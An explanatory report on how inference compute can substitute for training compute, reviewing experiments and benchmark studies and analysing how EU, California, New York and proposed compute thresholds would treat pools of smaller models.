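Picture a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute per task up the side, both on logarithmic scales. Each point is a system, and a curve joins all the systems that reach the same score. If the exchange rate k stays constant, the curve is

I = c × T^(−log₁₀ k),

where T is training compute, I is inference compute and c depends on the score. This is a straight downward slope on the chart. With k = 10, the product of T and I never changes. With k = 15, cutting training compute a hundredfold means using 225 times as much inference compute.

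Inference compute can replace training compute only within a limited range. If a model has had too little training, no amount of inference compute reaches the target score. Even a very well-trained model needs some inference compute to read the question and write an answer. A plot of inference compute against training compute for a fixed score is therefore roughly L-shaped, vertical at the left and flat at the right. An exchange rate between the two applies only around the bend, and the width of that range matters as much as the rate.

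### A board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the tradeoff between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a tree search looks ahead from the current position. A larger search takes more inference compute but needs no retraining.

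Jones trained about 200 networks of various sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. On the largest board, 9 × 9, the snapshots played with searches that examined 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Jones was surprised that inference compute could replace training compute so easily, since a single move takes so little compute compared with training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

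Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, because the player with twice the compute would draw two thirds of the numbers and so hold the highest one two thirds of the time. This game is equivalent to best-of-n with a perfect verifier. Jones allows that its match with the observed win rate may be a coincidence.

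Hex is a favourable case for search because its rules are exact, so the program can always compute what position a move leads to. An agent editing software or writing a legal memo can rarely predict the results of its actions this way. The experiments were also very small. The largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and GPT-3 used about three million times as much.

### Estimates for separate techniques

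Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far several techniques could stretch the trade in larger systems. Epoch AI reproduces their table of maximum ranges, and dividing one range by the other gives an average exchange rate for each technique:

| Technique | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model on less text | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | about 4 |
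| Tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 10 |
| Doing without pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 10 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 100 |

Pruning removes the less useful weights from a model, which reduces inference compute but requires more training. A developer short of training compute would therefore skip it.

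As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute. They thought combinations could save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Adding further techniques would help little, because many of them work in the same way and interfere with one another. For example, pruning and overtraining both make the model smaller.

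When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling needs by far the most extra inference compute of any method in the table for each order of magnitude of training compute it replaces. It can also replace the most training compute, because a developer can keep drawing samples long after the returns have become poor. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling can replace only one order of magnitude of training compute.

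The table's first row matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A developer who mainly wants to save training compute can instead train a larger model on less text. According to the table, this could cut training compute by a factor of up to 16 while raising inference compute by a factor of only 5, without sampling, voting or verifiers.

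Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for longer reasoning. This is a serious gap in the table, because longer reasoning has become a standard way to use extra inference compute since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length.

### Equal total compute

Whether a swap saves compute overall depends on how many questions the model will answer, as well as on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* addressed this by comparing a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, giving both the same total compute for training and inference.

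If a model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same text, both its training compute and its inference compute are M times as high. The small model can use all of that difference at inference. This lets it use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times the compute of one ordinary answer, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life divided by the number it was trained on. (The 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference.) With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use 258 times its ordinary compute on every question. With R = 0.79 it can use 63 times, and with R = 22 only 16 times.

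The comparison used competition mathematics questions sorted into five levels of difficulty. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, especially when R was low. The larger model often did better on the hardest two levels, or when R was 22.

Several choices favoured the small model. It had extra training to revise its answers and a verifier to choose among them, while the large model gave one plain answer. The compute totals also left out the 2,048 answers drawn per question to determine its difficulty. The large model was trained on the same amount of text as the small one, which is not the best use of 14 times the compute, so a better-planned large model would probably have been harder to beat.

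Epoch AI used the exchange rate to find the split that minimises total compute. Suppose that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 10^α times as much inference compute. Cutting training by t OOMs changes the total to

T / 10ᵗ + I × 10^(αt),

where I now means all the inference over the model's life. The total is lowest when T = αI. With α = 1, training and inference should each take half of the compute. With α = 1.45, training should take 59%.

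A developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference has trained too little. At α = 1, ten times as much training would cut inference to 10 units, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Replacing training with inference reduces total compute only for a model that will see little use. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have a strong incentive to train more so that they need less inference.

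### A measurement that includes reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute, using public test results that included models that reason at length. The study was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours strict limits on AI development. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing company that describes its procedures in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

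Ruiloba Portilla used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models by training compute into groups half an order of magnitude wide, divided each group's results into eight bands by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten highest scores in each band. These averages form one curve per group.

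On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% at 111,300 output tokens for the whole benchmark, while the curve for models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP reached it at 1.6 million. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP also needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and gains shrank in every training-compute group as token use rose. When Ruiloba Portilla sorted models by release date, newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the best score came at a larger token count than it had for older models. But scores still levelled off in every period, and the model that used the most tokens usually didn't have the best score.

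These plateaus are hard to interpret because the curves connect different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. If the models that generate the most tokens are also slightly worse for other reasons, the curve will flatten or fall even if each would score higher with more tokens. Curves also flatten when scores approach 100%, as the best GPQA Diamond scores now do.

The groups also mix models of different dates, so newer training methods may make extra tokens look like a better substitute than they are.

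The largest omission is repeated sampling. All the data come from models answering in the ordinary way, with longer or shorter reasoning, so the result does not cover best-of-n, voting or pools of models. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this and also notes that the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics.

### Two models released together

OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so a difference in release dates can't distort a comparison between them. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nine times as much as the smaller one. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low and high reasoning effort on a range of benchmarks.

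The larger model scored higher at any given number of tokens. Each model's gain from longer reasoning varied a great deal by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast with additional tokens, so the smaller model would fall further behind if both reasoned for longer. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

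Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, which agrees with the earlier result on competition mathematics. A smaller model that gains less from each token is a worse substitute on hard tasks, although the study's conclusion describes this result as inference substituting best there. Each model has only two points per benchmark, so a single noisy score could change a slope considerably, and a plateau would not be visible.

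### Checking the headline figure

Ruiloba Portilla's headline estimate is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But 1.6 million tokens is 14.4 times 111,300 tokens, an increase of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. An increase of 1.4 would require 25 times as many tokens.

Even the corrected figure is rough. Because each group is half an OOM wide, the typical models in the two groups could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. A tenfold cut in training compute would require about 200 times as many tokens if the gap is 0.5 OOMs, and about 6 times as many if it is 1.5. Errors in the estimates of training compute widen the range further.

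A smaller model that generates 14 times as many tokens uses less than 14 times as much inference compute, because it uses less compute for each token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so its training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Parameters therefore grow with the square root of training compute, and a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. It also uses about a third as much compute per token, so replacing the larger model takes 14.4 × 0.316, or about 4.5, times as much inference compute.

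That exchange rate is much more favorable than the headline suggests, but it depends on model sizes that may be wrong. The two gpt-oss models differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters (3.6 and 5.1 billion). If model sizes in the two groups differed by the same ratio as these two, the exchange rate would be about 10. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla rule by about 42% a year, so groups with different release dates would differ in how closely they follow the rule.

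### When the saving runs out

The smaller model saves compute once, during training, and then uses more on every question. The number of questions after which the saving is gone is

(T₂ − T₁) / (F₁ − F₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the training compute of the smaller and larger models, and F₁ and F₂ are the compute each uses per question. The GPQA Diamond figures give an estimate:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
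|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Parameters, from 120N² | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Output tokens for 198 questions | 1,600,000 | 111,300 |
| Output tokens per question | 8,081 | 562 |
| Compute per question, from 2N per token | 1.48 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |

The smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses an extra 1.15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per question, so it uses less compute overall until it has answered about 7.8 billion questions. At OpenAI's old rate of 100 billion tokens a day, the larger model would write 178 million answers of this length daily. Answering that many questions a day with the smaller model would use up the saving in about six weeks. A laboratory with a million hard questions would use about 0.01% of it.

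This calculation assumes that both models follow the Chinchilla rule, that their training compute is exactly 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and that future questions resemble those in GPQA Diamond. It leaves out the compute used to read the question and the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text. It also counts training and inference FLOP equally, although chips often run less efficiently at inference because they are idle more of the time while data arrives from memory.

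The result also assumes that Artificial Analysis ran GPQA Diamond only once. The company lists ten repeats for AIME 2025 but gives no number for GPQA Diamond, and Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes sampling each question five times. If the token counts covered five runs, each question would take a fifth as many tokens and the saving would last for 39 billion questions. A single run seems more likely, because with five the larger model would have written only about 112 tokens per answer, very few for a graduate-level science question.

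Model size makes a bigger difference. If the models had as few active parameters as the gpt-oss pair but the same training compute and token counts as before, each answer would use so little compute that it would take about 170 billion questions to use up the saving in training compute.

At worse exchange rates, the extra inference uses up the training savings after fewer answers. In the extreme case in Villalobos and Atkinson's table, where checking answers takes little compute, saving three orders of magnitude of training compute takes six orders of magnitude more inference compute. If one answer from the larger model takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the substitute would use 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per answer. It would save almost 10²⁵ FLOP in training and use that up after about 31,000 answers. That is enough for someone who needs a few important proofs, but far too few for a public service.

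### Long tasks

Answering a GPQA question takes a few thousand tokens at most for many models, while an agent working in a computer terminal can use millions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much large budgets help on longer tasks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They studied twelve models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When an agent's context filled up, a summary replaced the earlier text. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the largest budget that testers commonly use with their own limit:

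| Benchmark | Usual budget | New limit | Increase | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 points |

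HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with scores barely rising when the models used over 600 times as many tokens. The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

These gains would shrink in ordinary use, because the researchers let an agent submit many answers and counted the attempt as a success if any was right. In half the attempts, the agent also learned whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks.

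AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares inference compute with a better model more directly, using cybersecurity tests. It measures the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

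With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model beat the frontier model's result at the smaller budget. It was far behind when both had the same budget, and the absolute gap grew from under an hour and a half at the smaller budget to about ten hours at the larger one. These results don't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because AISI does not report the models' training compute and newer models also benefit from better methods. They do show that whether a weaker model matches a frontier model depends heavily on the frontier model's token budget.

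AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget in these tests added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady progress takes exponentially more compute. About 8% of tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Even so, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost only around $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that the same scaling may not hold for all software engineering, citing results from the research group METR.

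Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed grew roughly as the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI puts this at thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round figures rise faster than the exponent implies, since even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

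With large inference budgets, the break-even point is reached after far fewer tasks. If the smaller model in the earlier calculation needs 50 million tokens for a task and the larger one needs a fourteenth of that, the smaller model would use an extra 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task. Its training savings would then be gone after about 1.3 million tasks, instead of 7.8 billion questions. Nobody has shown that the ratio of 14 holds for such long tasks. Evidence that stronger models gain more from large budgets suggests that the ratio would be higher, so the savings would run out even sooner. However, 2N FLOP per token probably overstates the compute, because much of an agent's token count is text that it has already read, and systems can often store the results of that reading.

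### Why extra tokens stop helping

Many of the agents tested by McFadyen and colleagues kept repeating the same answer while they still had plenty of their token budget left. The researchers stopped an attempt when a judge model classified three submissions in a row as essentially the same. This ended 86% of failed attempts on FrontierMath, 91% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro, counting only attempts in which the agent had learned that its answers were wrong. Some agents might have recovered if allowed to continue, but repeating an answer after learning that it is wrong is not a promising sign.

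On TerminalBench the figure was 61%, and the other failed attempts used up all their tokens. An agent in a terminal gets new information when it runs a program and sees an error, and it can then try something else. A model answering a medical question without tools can use only what it already knows.

Independent fresh starts are one way out of a rut. Using the same attempts, the researchers compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They measured coverage, so a group of ten succeeded if any run did:

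| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the question-and-answer benchmarks, but someone would still have to identify the right answer. (HealthBench normally gives partial credit, but here an answer passed if it scored above the median.) On the three benchmarks that involve tools, splitting the token budget helped only when the total was close to the limit, because short runs ended before the agent had got far enough. On FrontierMath, ten runs beat one only at 9 to 10 million tokens. Substituting repeated samples from a small model for a larger training run therefore takes a lot of inference compute on long tasks, because each sample needs a large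 token budget.

Older models gained more from fresh starts than newer ones did. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. This is mildly encouraging for people with weaker models, although those models also had more room to improve.

Giving an agent more tokens can eventually raise the cost per success. AISI calculated this for difficult cyber tasks by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success was high at small token budgets because almost no attempts succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again once most of the extra tokens went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake. A developer using inference compute to replace training would want to stop each attempt near the budget with the lowest cost per success, then start a new one.

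### Fewer answers at once

A developer has a limited number of chips, so using more compute per answer means producing fewer answers at once. At an exchange rate of 4.5, chips that could handle 1,000 users of the larger model could handle about 220 users of its substitute at the same quality and speed of service. If the two models were equally large, they could handle about 70 users of the substitute.

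The gap is wider for a developer that couldn't do the larger training run because it had too few chips. With a tenth of its rival's chips, it can train a model with a tenth of the compute in the same time. That model then needs 4.5 times as much compute per answer to match the quality of the rival's. If both developers switch all their chips from training to answering questions, the one with fewer chips produces about 1/45 as many answers of equal quality.

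Users may also have to wait longer. A model that reasons through 14 times as many tokens has to generate them one after another, and a smaller model's higher speed may offset only part of the delay. Repeated sampling avoids most of the delay because the samples can run in parallel, but a single question then occupies many chips at once.

This matters for economic forecasts because they depend on both how much work AI can do and how hard that work can be. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy, training compute and inference compute together determine what share of work tasks AI can perform and how much AI labour is available for each. Chips that spend longer on every task to make up for weak training cannot run additional "digital workers" at the same time. A substitute might therefore perform the same tasks as a frontier model but have a much smaller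 effect on the economy.

Falling prices make extra inference more affordable. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is unstable. A weighted average gives 32,000, or 27 without one unusual group of models. Part of the fall comes from better-trained models, which a developer without access to large training runs would have to get from someone else. Cheaper chips help the owner of the larger model equally, so they can still run several times as many copies for the same money.

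## What rules based on training compute count and what they miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. If inference compute or a pool of smaller models can replace part of a large training run, some capable systems will fall outside those laws. How many do depends on how each law defines training.

### The European Union's two lines

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, criteria that GPT-3 would meet.

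Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026. The underlying test is whether the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can therefore argue that it falls short of them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

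For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the Commission counts all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers, all the compute used to write them counts if the developer trains on the best ten, but none of it counts if the developer just returns the best one to a customer.

The total leaves out some large uses of compute. It excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download. When a small model learns from a larger one's answers, the total also excludes the compute that trained the larger model and any reward models used in the process.

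When a developer averages the weights of several models to produce a new one, the Commission adds together the training compute of all the original models. The counting rules do not mention models that keep their separate weights and vote, or that a router calls in turn, so each of these models apparently has its own total.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this.

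These guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of the law, on which it bases enforcement, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently. The guidelines allow estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and the same list. Neither list mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

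Both laws also have a revenue test. In New York, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. New York originally defined these large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

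The revenue test only adds duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are also outside the New York law.

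### A proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has proposed much stricter limits, through an international agreement that would bar anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is a safe way to do it. According to Ruiloba Portilla's summary, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training runs (which refine a model after its main training) above 10²³ FLOP.

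These limits are low by current standards. By Epoch AI's estimate of about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, gpt-oss-20b would fall in the monitored range. Training gpt-oss-120b would be illegal, as would training Qwen3-8B if the earlier estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is right.

### Ten small models under each rule

Suppose a company offers a service built on ten language models, each trained separately with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each model might have 87 billion parameters and the amount of training text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, or about four billion parameters and the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. The service sends each question to all ten models and combines their answers.

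| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Each model (9 × 10²³) | All ten added together (9 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Above | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| Proposed halt, monitored runs | 10²² | Above | Above |
| Proposed halt, prohibited runs | 10²⁴ | Below | Above |

In the EU, each model's developer would have basic documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open models. The company running the service would have the AI Act's duties for that type of AI system. Nobody would have to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designated one of the models as posing them. Neither American law would cover the service, regardless of its revenue.

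Adding up the training compute of the ten models would not change the result under any existing law, because the total is 10% below the EU's threshold. Twelve such models would total 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 8% above it. If the company averaged the weights of those twelve into one model, the EU would count the full total and presume that the model poses systemic risk, but it would not presume this if the twelve stayed separate and voted on each answer.

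New York's definition is slightly more open to interpretation. It describes an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, and a lawyer could argue that a pool of models fits. The pool would still have only 9% of the compute needed to qualify.

Of these rules, only the proposed halt would require an official to approve all ten training runs. The official would know that the models existed, but might approve each run without knowing that a company planned to combine them. Each run would be only 10% below the prohibition threshold, a smaller gap than the error the Commission accepts in compute estimates.

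### Ord's case against the thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main argument against these thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). Regulators set a threshold to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that are not. But if a developer can make a trained model more capable by giving it more inference compute, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute.

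The example comes from a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training:

effective training OOMs = training OOMs + 0.7 × extra inference OOMs.

For the example, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates behind the rule range from 0.5 to 1, so the result could be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. At 0.7, one of the ten models in the service would need about 31 times its normal inference compute to perform like a model at the EU's threshold, and about 840 times to match one at the American threshold. If all ten answered every question three times, the service would use 30 times the compute of a single answer. But nobody has shown that the rule holds for pools of models, and the earlier comparisons of small pools with GPT-5 suggest that it overstates the gain from extra inference compute.

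The rule is also doubtful for a factor of 10,000, since most ways of using extra inference stop helping long before that. Ord acknowledges these limits but expects developers to keep raising them. He points out that on one set of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scored far higher. But o3 was also newer and better trained, so the comparison can't show how much extra inference alone would have improved o1-mini's score.

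The argument is strongest for a small number of important tasks. Using 100,000 times the normal compute for every user would be impossible, but someone who wants one dangerous piece of information might pay for it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025, revised October 2025) makes the same point about stolen models. If frontier models need a lot of inference, stealing one is less useful to a thief who wants to run a large business, but more models become good enough for a thief who has only a few questions.

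The revised version is more cautious. In February, Ord wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October, Ord had softened this to "potentially undermine". Ord now stresses that large models benefit from inference too, that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute, and that regulators need not abandon thresholds.

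In a second form of the argument, developers use inference to make better training data. A model thinks for a long time about each problem, a new model learns to give the same answers quickly, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way and reached about professional level even without searching ahead. Nobody outside the large companies knows how well this works for language models, and Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial: models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and the cost of running them is falling, which would make the cycle cheaper. The EU's count would include most of this inference, but Ord worries that the EU's rules apply only once a model reaches the market, so a company could build a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers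 to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their frontier models internally.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) had already replied to part of this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that training compute is a very crude measure of risk. It is a loose guide to how well a model predicts text, which is a loose guide to the model's abilities, which are a loose guide to its risks. They therefore want regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter. Models above it would get closer attention, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer must take.

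Training compute is a practical basis for rules. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. A model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but no one can test them before the model is trained.

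Using the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It does much less to catch dangerous systems whose models fall below the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, each model in the ten-model service would cost about $630,000 to train, and all ten together would cost less than a single run at the EU's threshold. If the filter considers each model separately, the service would never undergo the tests that might show what it can do.

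Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily dodge a compute threshold, because cutting a model's training compute makes the model worse. That is true of the model by itself, but Ord points out that its owner can recover some of the lost performance by using more compute when running it.

Their advice to count only the main training run (pre-training) is out of date. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. The EU, California and New York were right to count later training as well.

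### What training compute still limits

Ruiloba Portilla replies more directly to Ord. If extra tokens eventually stop helping, as they did in that study, training compute limits what inference can add, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁷, however much inference compute it uses. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from inference.

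The study did not cover repeated sampling, however, and the ceiling might be higher for a system that draws thousands of answers and uses a proof checker to choose among them. For the ten-model service, we can learn from the study what each model can do alone, but very little about what the ten can do together.

How reassuring the result is also depends on the purpose of the threshold. The EU's law is about models that match the most advanced ones of the day. If those models can use extra inference too, a smaller model given a lot of inference compute will usually remain behind them, and the law can reasonably exclude it. A halt is meant to keep *every* system below some dangerous level, so it isn't enough for small models to stay behind large ones. Nobody may train the large ones under a halt, and the strongest systems would be permitted models with as much inference as their owners could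 afford. MIRI's team would need to know the absolute level of capability such systems can reach, which this study does not measure.

### Frontier models below the line

Even without ensembles, a frontier model can fall below a fixed compute threshold, because improved algorithms let developers train more capable models with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

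Some of the most capable models in the world may not count as frontier models under the American definitions. A company that has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has duties under both laws, but New York requires a published report only for models above that threshold. If a company's best model stayed below it, the public might get a report on an older, weaker model but none on the best one.

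Outsiders often cannot tell which models exceed the compute threshold. Ruiloba Portilla notes that they have only rough estimates of training compute for most closed models. Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them.

Heim and Koessler foresaw that better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, but expected this to happen gradually. The estimates cited earlier put the improvement at a factor of two to six a year, which is fast compared with the pace of legislation. After three years at those rates, matching the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take only between 4.6 × 10²³ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the fastest rate, if the trend held at every scale, any one of the ten models could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models on its own.

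The EU, by contrast, faces pressure to raise its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would keep attention on the largest training runs but would miss more models that are powerful because of better methods or heavy inference.

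### Lower thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower the training compute threshold to account for what extra inference compute might add. By Ord's rule of thumb, allowing for 100 times the normal inference compute means dividing the threshold by 10^(0.7 × 2), or about 25. The EU's threshold would fall to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cover all ten models. Allowing for only ten times the normal inference compute would lower it to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still too high to cover them. The American threshold would cover them only if it were lowered to allow for nearly 1,000 times the normal inference compute.

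At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $280,000. A threshold that low would subject many small companies and some university laboratories to duties designed for the largest developers, and regulators would have far more models to examine. Companies could also build pools of even smaller models. They would lose some performance with each reduction in size, but the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

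Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from a lot of inference. The post-training condition could in principle exclude some harmless models, but it might not exclude many, because most new language models now get some training in long reasoning. The ten-model service would fall 10% below the lower threshold.

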